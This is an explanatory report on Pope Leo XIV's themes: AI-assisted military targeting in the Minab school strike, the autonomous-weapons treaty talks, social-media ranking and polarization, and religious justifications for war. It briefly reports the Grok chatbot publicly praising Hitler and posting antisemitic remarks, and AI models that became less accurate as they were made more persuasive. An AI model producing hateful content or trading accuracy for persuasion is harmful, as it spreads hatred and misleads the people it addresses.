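One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while Klare reports more than 170 dead. The building had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported from satellite images that by early 2016 a wall separated the building from the base and it had its own entrances. The school also had a website and was active on social media, according to Air Force Times.

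The first explanation was human error. According to Klare, American officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. The Decoder, citing the LA Times, reports that an analyst noticed the change at the site in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry.

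The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old images. If so, their age cannot be the whole explanation, because images from 2019 would have been taken after the wall went up, and the analyst saw the change that same year. To spot the change, someone had to compare the images with older ones, or ask why a naval building had a separate entrance and a play area.

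In September, reports of an unreleased Pentagon inquiry described a larger role for AI. Investigators found that outdated intelligence, stale images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting had all contributed to the strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that the military had cut staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and that American personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school. Its headline overstates these findings, which list the software as one of several causes. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported.

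Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That would not contradict Palantir if the software correctly processed a false record. Maven's map outlines possible targets in yellow and protected places, such as schools and hospitals, in blue, but it can outline a school in blue only if the data identify it as a school.

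The explanations are therefore more compatible than the headlines suggest. Analysts left a wrong entry in the database, the software may have proposed it as a target, and too few people were there to question it. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, likewise attributes the disaster to an intelligence record that was not updated after the site changed. It is still unknown whether Maven merely passed on an old entry or moved it up the list, and whether the last reviewer looked at anything else.

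Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided this error, because even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. That is plausible if someone had told the system to run such a search. But the 2019 note shows how easily a fact recorded in one military computer can fail to reach another, and a better program with the same gap in its data would have made the same mistake.

### What officials and the company have said

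The Pentagon opened a formal investigation into the school strike in March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), but it had not released its findings by 26 November, the day of Leo's address. More than 120 House Democrats had asked whether the military used Maven to identify the school as a target. In July, President Trump dismissed the evidence of American responsibility as "AI" (Zhang, *Trump Shrugs Off Minab Strike That Killed Over 100 Children*, 2026), though internal Pentagon investigations had already pointed to the United States.

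A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran, and that Iran's government had committed crimes against humanity in suppressing protests, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reported that the mission's findings about American attacks included the school. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

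Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes from the available analyses that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he too believed a human had made the final decision.

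Amodei and Petraeus may well be right, but neither was reporting the findings of an investigation. Amodei's uncertainty also suggests that a company whose model runs inside a classified military system may be unable to see what soldiers ask it, so the people who best understand the model's weaknesses may never learn how it failed. That would make Leo's demand for clear responsibility from designer to user hard to meet.

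### How approval becomes a formality

Researchers call the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily "automation bias". Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, who fears that it could make approving targets "a mere formality". Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review the intelligence that mistakes will follow. He also thinks leaders have confused the speed and number of strikes with success. In July the American commander in the region reportedly told Washington that his forces had nearly run out of listed targets, but Iran was still fighting in November.

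The most detailed allegations about hasty approval come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was a man, even though they knew the program was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army replied that it does not use AI to identify militants, and that analysts must examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, a human approved every strike, usually with little review of whether the target was a militant.

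Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is failing to check the results of decisions, which he thinks matters more than whether a human or a machine makes them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing practice will repeat the error faster. He added that militaries rarely ask developers for features that would prevent harm to civilians. For instance, a program could leave off its list any building whose entry nobody had checked for a year.

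Supporters of military AI say that it makes targeting more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept, Shabibi (2026) looked at the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian casualties rose, but Trump also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, around the time Maven began, and the number of strikes rose sharply. More strikes under looser rules could explain the increase in casualties without any effect from Maven, although The Intercept's headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, suggests that the software was to blame. The investigation still weakens the claim of greater accuracy, because those who make it ought to be able to produce evidence.

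Leo is therefore right about the direction of change if "decisions" includes choosing which people and buildings an officer will consider. Maven searched video in 2017, and by 2026 it was ranking targets and recommending how to attack them. If Leo meant the final decision, the evidence from the Iran war does not support his claim.

Some drones used in other conflicts come closer to operating autonomously. Many Ukrainian drones can steer themselves over the last stretch after a pilot has picked the target, so that Russian jamming does not stop them. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of such semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike. In 2021 a UN panel wrote that Turkish-made drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator had hunted retreating fighters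 in Libya, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone while operating on their own.

### The law that already applies

No treaty deals specifically with AI in war, but the general laws of war cover every weapon and every method of choosing targets. The most important text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not. If in doubt, they must presume that a school is civilian. The United States never ratified the protocol, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

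The word "feasible" is open to dispute. Looking up a building on the internet takes a minute, and an army whose software saves hours of work could reasonably spend some of that time checking. A commander under attack would answer that acting quickly matters more. A mistaken strike is not automatically a war crime. Whether it is one depends largely on what the attackers knew and what they failed to check, so the unreleased inquiry is important.

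### The Geneva decision

The Holy See had submitted its proposals to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 states parties. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. At their review conference in Geneva, most wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one.

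Talks on that mandate collapsed shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session and objections from Russia, according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument by consensus. States will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

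The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to The Science Diplomat, had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, which is slower than the two-year timetable. Russia argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it asked negotiators to balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests.

Russia's legal argument is partly right, because the duty to verify a target applies whatever the weapon. But when a weapon picks its target after launch, nobody can verify that target at the moment of attack. The commander can only judge beforehand what the weapon is likely to find, and existing law does not specify how long the weapon may search, over how large an area, or whether it may look for people. The states that wanted a treaty could have used it to settle these questions.

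Press accounts of the outcome differ in tone more than in substance. The New Indian Express ran a report by the news agency AFP under the headline *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), while Bot Mutiny wrote of a collapse. Jurist reported that Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

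The main change is to the expert group's task, since it already had a draft text and an earlier deadline. Its 2023 mandate asked only for elements of an instrument, and it now has two years to elaborate one. Either Russia or the United States can still block a binding text in 2028. Supporters could then negotiate elsewhere and accept a treaty without them, as other governments did with landmines in 1997. The landmine treaty led many countries to destroy their stocks, but Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states left it after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so a ban that binds only one side of a dangerous border may not last.

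A treaty on autonomous weapons would also probably have made no difference at Minab, because officers supposedly reviewed every target in Iran. The Red Cross has asked for a broader limit. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, spoke at the UN Security Council on 24 November, as the plenary opened in Rome. In its headline for her speech, the ICRC (2026) demanded that no "weapon, technology or method of war" put the fighting beyond human control. "Method of war" could include how an army compiles its target lists.

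### American policy and Maven's spread

The Pentagon set its basic policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before use, and developers must test them in realistic conditions.

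The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack. The "appropriate" level of human judgement can be high for a drone over a city and very low for a ship's gun shooting down missiles. Certain defensive systems under human supervision need no senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for other systems when there is an urgent military need. Like the Geneva talks, the directive deals with weapons, so its special reviews largely don't apply to a program that only recommends targets.

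The current administration has emphasised speed. A month before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy, O'Connor writes. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together. The target date for it to begin work is 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November that DefenseScoop reported on in December. The command's name does not indicate how much autonomy its drones will have.

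Suppliers have tried to set limits of their own, but a company's refusal restrains an army only until it finds another supplier. Klare reports that the government barred Anthropic from military work because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then recruited OpenAI and others in its place. The government has also said in a legal brief that it uses Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company, in Project Maven for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*.

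Other armies are buying the same software. On 27 November, the day after Leo's address, Poland signed a contract worth about $300 million for five years' access to Maven, according to *Poland Purchases Palantir’s Maven Software* (2026). Poland has ratified Additional Protocol I, which requires its commanders to verify their targets. The European Union's AI Act adds nothing to that duty because it exempts systems that serve only military purposes.

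## Do digital platforms amplify hatred between groups?

Platforms that rank posts by expected engagement can show people more hostility than a feed sorted by time would. Experiments suggest that hostile posts make users slightly colder towards their political opponents. The evidence that ranking leads to violence is much weaker.

Leo's remark at the plenary about fear and prejudice was mainly about digital environments. Crónica Viva's *Papa León XIV pide promover una cultura del encuentro en los jóvenes* (2026) prints it in full. His warning about turning thoughts and words into weapons applies to what people choose to say, on a platform or anywhere else. He had placed that warning beside a complaint about religious language in political battles in the 2026 peace message.

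### Platforms in *Magnifica humanitas*

Leo XIV writes in the encyclical that disinformation is older than AI but has found "a powerful amplifier" in it. He thinks those who control platforms can make one vision of reality look desirable to huge numbers of people. He also blames politicians, who reduce complex questions to "us or them" and cultivate fear and resentment. In section 225 he adds that influence campaigns run with AI can destabilise a country before any fighting starts. If nobody knows who ran the campaign, the country may retaliate too strongly or misjudge the danger.

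He mainly asks lawmakers for rules that make "the decision-making behind content selection" more transparent and protect personal data. He also wants serious journalism, age limits for children, and accountability for companies whose services harm minors. But he does not want an official arbiter of truth because, he writes, truthful information does not come from "centralized or automated control".

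The European Union already has rules of this kind. Under its Digital Services Act, platforms must explain the main criteria they use to order their feeds, and the largest must also assess the risks their systems create for society. *Magnifica Humanitas y la gobernanza jurídica de la inteligencia artificial*, a 2026 article in a Spanish journal, compares the encyclical with European digital law and finds the encyclical useful for lawyers despite its religious basis.

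### How ranking can favour a hostile post

When Leo discusses children, he criticises business models that "monetize attention and time". Platforms pursue that attention by ranking posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter, now X, ranked tweets in April 2023. For each tweet it might show, a program trained on past behaviour predicted how likely the user was to do each of ten things, such as repost it, reply to it or linger on it for two minutes. The program multiplied each probability by a fixed number of points, added up the results and put the tweets with the highest totals first.

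Twitter published the points its ranking program used that spring: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. Suppose the program has two posts to rank for a user in a town with a parish and a mosque. One is about a soup kitchen that the parish and the mosque run together. The other is a false rumour that Muslims plan to take over the parish school.

| Predicted action | Points | Soup kitchen | Rumour |
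|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 1% | 5% |
| Total score | | 0.195 | 0.715 |

The rumour scores almost four times as high, although the user is less likely to like it. Nearly all of its score comes from replies, which count the same whether the user agrees with the rumour or calls it a lie.

Twitter also subtracted 74 points times the probability that the user would mute the author or ask to see less of such posts. That would push the rumour below the soup kitchen if the predicted chance of either were above about 1 in 140. But the program predicts this for each user separately, so it can rank the rumour lower for people who would object while keeping it at the top for people who would enjoy it.

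A platform can amplify hatred even if nobody at the company wants it to. If the user replies, the program predicts more replies to similar posts. The author sees that the rumour got more responses than last week's photographs and writes another rumour, and other people copy the style.

### Experiments on hostile posts

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking favoured hostility. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and saved the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order. Ranked tweets expressed more hostility to the other political side than the latest ones did, by 0.24 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. The difference in anger among political tweets was much larger, at 0.75 standard deviations.

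Users also felt somewhat worse about the other side after reading ranked tweets, but they reported their feelings straight after each tweet, so the study cannot show that the effect lasts. They said they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the time-ordered ones.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, looked for a longer effect. Affective polarization is dislike of people in the other party, as opposed to disagreement with their policies. In summer 2024, they used a browser extension to change people's X feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for political violence, and flagged any post with at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts far down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'.

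Among the 1,256 people who finished the study, those who saw fewer flagged posts became about 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more became about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term American trend. Their estimates are imprecise, and the true benefit of hiding the posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but the researchers detected no difference in those emotions afterwards.

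They found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but flagged posts drew no more than milder political ones. This complicates the soup-kitchen example, because ranking may spread hostility partly by favouring political posts in general.

The longest test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), assigned 9,386 Americans to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. The alternative feeds promoted constructive posts or added reliable news, for example. On average, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly about their own party. The study's broader index of polarization fell by only 0.027 standard deviations.

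That result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which is modest evidence when researchers examine ten outcomes. But it is probably not due to chance, because the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction and the change in degrees was similar to Piccardi's. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy or on support for partisan violence.

### Why other studies found nothing

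During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users time-ordered feeds. In related experiments, they removed reshared posts or reduced posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes detectably affected polarization.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, found a similar result among 4,965 American users over seven weeks in 2023. Neither switching X's ranking on nor switching it off affected how people felt about the two parties. But switching it on made people's opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky favourably. Switching it off did not reverse the shift, apparently because people kept following the activist accounts they had found through the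 ranking. A study that only switches ranking off can therefore miss an effect that ranking had years earlier.

The studies also changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of one kind of hostile post, whereas a time-ordered feed changes the whole feed at once and still includes any hostile accounts the user follows. In addition, only about 1,200 of the people in Gauthier's study had started with the time-ordered feed, too few to reliably detect an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found.

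None of these experiments can measure how ranking has affected writers, because politicians and journalists kept writing for the ordinary feeds while a few thousand volunteers tried a different one. If ranking has made public figures harsher, everyone in the studies saw their harsher posts, including those with time-ordered feeds. Changing the feed for everyone might therefore have a larger effect, but nobody has tested this.

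### Hatred and violence against religious groups

Findings about American party supporters are weak evidence about the religious communities that concern the dicastery. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied posts attacking Muslims on an Indian video platform with about 200 million users. The experiment showed 2 million users randomly chosen posts and left 6 million with their usual ranked feed. Over a month, the random feed reduced users' views of toxic posts by 27%. But users who had previously seen very few toxic posts saw more, about 13 a month instead of 10.

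People who liked toxic posts sought them out. The chance that a user would share a toxic post after seeing it rose by 18%. A follow-up survey found no change in political attitudes and was precise enough to rule out a shift of even five percentage points. This evidence suggests that ranking mostly gives toxic posts to people who already want them, though a month is too short to show how they came to want them.

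The best-documented link between a platform and mass violence comes from Myanmar. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". The New York Times reported that military personnel had secretly run popular pages, including some about pop stars, and used them to spread anti-Muslim propaganda. Reuters reported that Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015. The company admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough.

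However, soldiers carried out much of the killing, and the state had driven out large numbers of Rohingya in 1978 and the early 1990s, long before Facebook existed. The case shows that a platform can help an army turn the public against a minority, but not how much ranking added, since propaganda would also have reached many people through a time-ordered feed.

The economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that when anti-refugee posts surged on Facebook in Germany, attacks on refugees rose more in towns with more Facebook users. The link largely disappeared during local internet failures and Facebook outages. This is good evidence that social media can contribute to attacks. But outages also stop people from messaging each other and organising, so the findings cannot isolate the effect of how Facebook ranks posts.

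The experiments on attitudes cannot show whether feeds cause violence. Very few people attack strangers, so a feed could leave the average user unchanged and still push a handful towards violence. It could also make millions of people feel slightly colder towards other groups without causing any attacks. Even the finding by Stray and colleagues on partisan violence is based on survey answers rather than behaviour.

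### Hateful and false content made with AI

AI has made hateful pictures and videos much cheaper to produce. In 2025 the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, published a collection of 1,326 AI-made images and videos attacking Indian Muslims. It counted about 27 million interactions with them, but many of the people who interacted may already have disliked Muslims, as Kalra's results would suggest.

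Lies can still stir up hatred without AI. After a teenager murdered three girls in Southport, England, in July 2024, people online falsely claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker, and rioters attacked the town's mosque. An account on X posted an AI-made picture of men in Muslim dress, one waving a knife, behind a crying child. But the claim that did most to direct anger at Muslims consisted of an invented name and a few words of text.

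A chatbot can also produce hateful content without a propagandist directing it. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in public replies on X after xAI changed its instructions. The company apologised and reversed the change.

The evidence on AI persuasion is mixed. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 that conversations with AI models could change the political opinions of people in Britain, and that methods which made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that talking to a model reduced believers' confidence in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. Leo is right that AI increases the supply of falsehoods, but its effect on people's beliefs depends on who sets up the conversation. Neither experiment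 measured hatred of a religious group.

### Remedies and free speech

Platforms seem able to adjust their ranking without losing much use, but abandoning it reduces use far more. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the alternative feeds reduced use of Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and increased use of X by about 19 seconds. Kalra's random feed cut use by 35%, and the people most interested in toxic posts spent more time on other apps. Users may still dislike an adjusted ranking. Those who received extra news or posts that challenged political stereotypes reported slightly worse experiences.

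Asking users what they want is not enough either. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed that put each person's preferred tweets first. It was less angry and hostile overall, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so such a feed would do little against the "us or them" thinking Leo describes.

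Platforms can remove direct calls for violence, but this requires reviewers who know the language and act quickly. Facebook banned Myanmar's army chief in August 2018, a year after the expulsions began. Removing posts and changing how they are ranked also do little about private messages. Kalra notes that users of the Indian platform usually share its posts through apps such as WhatsApp, which does not rank messages by engagement. WhatsApp limited how many chats a user could forward a message to at once, and said that this cut forwarding by a quarter. The limit slows true messages as well as false ones, but it doesn't require anyone to judge their content.

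Education gives users more protection without restricting anyone's speech. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues showed short videos about manipulation techniques as advertisements on YouTube, and viewers became about 5% better at recognising the techniques. Leo's wish to teach young people to communicate responsibly covers what they post as well as what they believe, but neither approach changes how platforms rank posts.

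Critics fear that rules against hostility will silence legitimate opinions. The eight signs in Piccardi's experiment included opposition to cooperation between the parties, which is a respectable political position, and biased judgement of disputed facts, where someone has to decide what counts as biased. Requiring four signs before flagging a post reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A program that demotes outrage might also bury a Rohingya survivor's account of a massacre. Leo would have reason to object, because he urges people to denounce injustice in the same section of *Magnifica humanitas* where he asks them to disarm their words.

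Demoting a post is milder than deleting it but harder to challenge, because the author may never find out. Defenders of changing the ranking can reply that no order is neutral, since even a time-ordered feed favours people who post constantly. Leo's demand for transparency is therefore more useful than a demand that platforms stop ranking, because users can't dispute criteria they don't know.

Governments differ in how far they can intervene. In 2024 the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as protected expression, which makes it hard for American lawmakers to dictate how platforms rank posts. The EU requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Offering this choice may not change much by itself. X already offered a time-ordered feed in 2023, but 76% of the people Gauthier and colleagues recruited were using the ranked feed, which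 was the default.

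## How is religion used to justify war, and how do religious leaders answer?

Leaders justify war with religion by presenting a political aim as God's will, which makes it harder for believers to object and for governments to compromise. Popes and other religious leaders have answered mainly by declaring that no war is holy and by gathering to pray for peace. There is no good evidence that these gatherings have ended a war. Religious mediators who dealt directly with the warring sides have a better, though short, record.

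### What counts as manipulation

In the plenary address, Leo XIV listed the manipulation of religion for political ends among the challenges to peace, but he did not define it or accuse anyone. A reasonable definition is that leaders manipulate religion when they use its authority to win support for something they would have done anyway. A sincere religious reason helps determine what a person does and refuses to do. A woman who enlists because she believes God wants her to protect her neighbours has such a reason, and Catholic teaching on legitimate defence lets her act on it.

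Outsiders can't read motives, and many leaders are probably sincere and calculating at once, but their behaviour gives some clues. A belief is more likely to be sincere if the believer acts on it at a disadvantage to themselves, as when a general who is winning agrees to a truce for a holy day. Sincerity is also more likely if the speaker admits that God may disagree. Abraham Lincoln did this in 1865, near the end of the American Civil War, when he said that both sides read the same Bible and prayed to the same God, who could not answer the prayers of both. Manipulation is more likely when a leader punishes believers who draw the opposite conclusion from the same faith.

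The political scientist Monica Duffy Toft describes a process she calls "religious outbidding", in which politicians who fear losing power try to look more devout than their rivals, the rivals respond in kind, and each side's demands become harder to give up. Even politicians who used religion cynically can find themselves unable to back down, because supporters who believed their claims will not accept a compromise.

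### The "holy war" in Ukraine

On 27 March 2024 the World Russian People's Council, a public body headed by Patriarch Kirill of Moscow, declared that Russia's war in Ukraine was spiritually and morally a "Holy War". The council said Russia was defending the single spiritual space of "Holy Rus'", the medieval Christian realm from which Russians, Ukrainians and Belarusians trace their faith, and protecting the world from a West that had fallen into Satanism. It also called for all of Ukraine to come under Russia's exclusive influence and made proposals on birth rates, migration and town planning. ABC News' *Pope says 'there is no such thing as a holy war'* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the "holy war" justification to the Russian Orthodox Church itself. This attribution is a little loose because the council is not the Church's governing synod, although Kirill leads both.

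Kirill had already answered this charge in May 2023, when he told a delegation from the World Council of Churches that by "holy war" he meant a metaphysical struggle, and agreed that no armed conflict could be holy. The World Council later said it could not reconcile the 2024 declaration with what he had told its delegation. Kirill and Russian officials also say that Russia is protecting Orthodox Christians from persecution. Ukraine's actions have lent this argument some support. In August 2024 its parliament banned the Russian Orthodox Church and allowed courts to ban religious bodies tied to it, and the UN's human rights office raised concerns about religious freedom. But the law came two and a half years after the invasion, so it cannot have been a reason for invading.

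The treatment of dissenting priests is better evidence of manipulation than the declaration. Kirill ordered his clergy to read a prayer for victory. A Moscow priest, Ioann Koval, replaced "victory" with "peace", which removed the prayer's support for one side's army without changing the faith. A church court defrocked him for this in 2023. Patriarch Bartholomew of Constantinople, who has a primacy of honour among Orthodox bishops, restored him to the priesthood.

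Pope Francis first tried to answer Kirill in private. According to Francis, Kirill spent twenty minutes of a video call three weeks into the invasion reading out justifications for the war, and Francis replied that the two of them were not "clerics of the state". Francis later told an Italian newspaper that Kirill could not become "Putin's altar boy". The Moscow Patriarchate complained about Francis's tone, and Kirill did not change his position.

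### Religious language in the Iran war

Every side in the Iran war has defended its conduct in religious terms, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. American officials, notably US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, have presented the war as a Christian nation's fight to vanquish its foes, the AP reported. Hegseth used such language before the war. He published the book *American Crusade* in 2020, has the crusaders' cry "Deus vult" (God wills it) tattooed on his arm, and began holding Christian services at the Pentagon in 2025.

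Hegseth's defenders say he is openly practising his faith, as American law allows. In 2024, JD Vance called reports connecting the tattoo with extremism "anti-Christian bigotry". Vance later offered a stronger defence when he asked whether God had been with the soldiers who liberated France. On the evening of D-Day, Franklin Roosevelt led Americans in a radio prayer for victory, and few people now call that manipulation. But Roosevelt was asking for God's help in a war he justified on other grounds. An official who treats the nation's Christianity as part of the reason for fighting is offering a justification that a Muslim American soldier cannot share.

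Iran's rulers can say that they were attacked. Most jurists in Shia Islam, the country's official religion, have taught that Muslims must defend themselves when attacked, but that only the hidden Imam, a religious leader whose return Shia Muslims await, may begin an offensive holy war. This religious argument for self-defence is a serious one, and it resembles the Catholic argument for legitimate defence. But the same government also uses religion against its own citizens. Its courts have sentenced protesters to death for "waging war against God", a charge that treats opposition to the state as an offence against religion.

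Israel's leaders have drawn on the Hebrew Bible. They named their June 2025 attack on Iran "Rising Lion", after a verse in the Book of Numbers. At the start of the ground war in Gaza in October 2023, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told Israelis to remember what Amalek had done to them. In another biblical passage, God orders King Saul to exterminate the people of Amalek, including the children. South Africa cited the remark when it accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice. Netanyahu's office replied that he had meant Hamas and its massacre of Israelis, and that Israel's Holocaust memorial displays the same verse. That is a fair point about the verse, which Jews have long used to remember persecution. But a prime minister addressing an army has to consider how soldiers who know the rest of the story will interpret his words.

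Leo has repeatedly rejected the use of religious language to justify war. At a prayer for peace in 2026, Omnes reported, he complained that people were dragging God's name into "discourses of death". He rarely says whom he is criticizing, so each government can assume he means another.

### The claim that no war is holy

In his video message of 27 October 2026, Leo XIV told religious leaders that "there is no such thing as a holy war: only peace is holy". He supported this with a line from *Magnifica humanitas*: "to fight in the name of religion means attacking religion itself".

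Leo clearly means that nobody *should* regard a war as holy, but his claim is false as a statement about history. Pope Urban II launched the First Crusade in 1095 and promised spiritual rewards to those who went. Joan of Arc, whom the Church declared a saint in 1920, said that God had sent her to drive the English out of France. In the Book of Joshua, God orders the Israelites to conquer Canaan. Recent popes have admitted that Christians once regarded wars as holy. At Assisi in 2011, Benedict XVI acknowledged "with great shame" that Christians had used force in the name of their faith.

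The claim is also compatible with legitimate defence, since a war that meets the traditional conditions may be just without being holy. The difference is large in practice, because a government fighting a just war can stop if it finds that the war no longer has a chance of success or is doing more harm than good. If it believes God commanded the war, neither finding is a reason to stop. The political scientist Isak Svensson found in 2007 that civil wars were less likely to end in a negotiated settlement when one side had made explicitly religious demands. A difference of religion between the sides had no such effect. This supports Leo's concern about religious justification, though people may also be more likely to make religious demands in conflicts that are already hard to settle.

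It is harder to answer a believer who says that God *has* commanded a war. Leo holds that a message of peace is central to the great spiritual paths, but no evidence could prove him wrong if he treats every violent reading of a religion as a departure from its centre. The historian Scott Appleby has argued that the sacred is ambivalent, and that the same devotion can produce a martyr for peace or a killer. On that view, leaders who say their religion is peaceful must also persuade their own followers that its texts support this.

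In October 2025, Leo said that people who practise religion without prayer risk misusing religion "even to the point of killing", according to AsiaNews' *Leo XIV expresses hope that the prayers of religions for peace*. But Kirill's clergy pray for victory, and Hegseth's Pentagon holds worship services. Prayer can make people humbler or more certain that God agrees with them. Leo seems to know this, since he has also said that God does not hear the prayers of those who wage war.

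### The first Assisi meeting

John Paul II invited the world's religious leaders to meet in Assisi on 27 October 1986, during the Cold War. The Dalai Lama and the Archbishop of Canterbury were among those who came. Two weeks earlier, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had met at Reykjavik and failed to agree on abolishing their nuclear missiles. Assisi was the home of Saint Francis, who had crossed the lines during a crusade to speak with the Sultan of Egypt.

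The Pope was careful to say that the participants would not pray together but would be together to pray. After he had welcomed them, each religion went to a separate place in the town to pray in its own way. They then walked to the square by the Basilica of Saint Francis, where each group prayed in turn while the others listened. They fasted until the evening. They did not recite a common prayer. A common prayer would have required Buddhists and Christians, for instance, to agree on whom they were addressing. Even with this arrangement, Catholics continued to disagree about whether the meeting was compatible with Church doctrine.

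John Paul had also asked for a truce in every war that day. Several governments and rebel groups said they would observe it, but the truce did not lead to lasting peace anywhere. In his closing speech he compared peace to a workshop open to everyone, not only to specialists, and confessed that Catholics had not always been peacemakers.

The Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay movement based in Rome, helped organise the day. Its founder, Andrea Riccardi, says John Paul thought religions could be water thrown on the fire of war, according to Famiglia Cristiana's *Andrea Riccardi* (2026). Kleyboldt reports in *Vor 40 Jahren* (2026) that the meeting was supposed to happen only once, and that some people feared a sequel would become a spectacle of little value. John Paul encouraged Sant'Egidio to continue anyway, and it has held similar meetings in many European cities.

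### The fortieth anniversary

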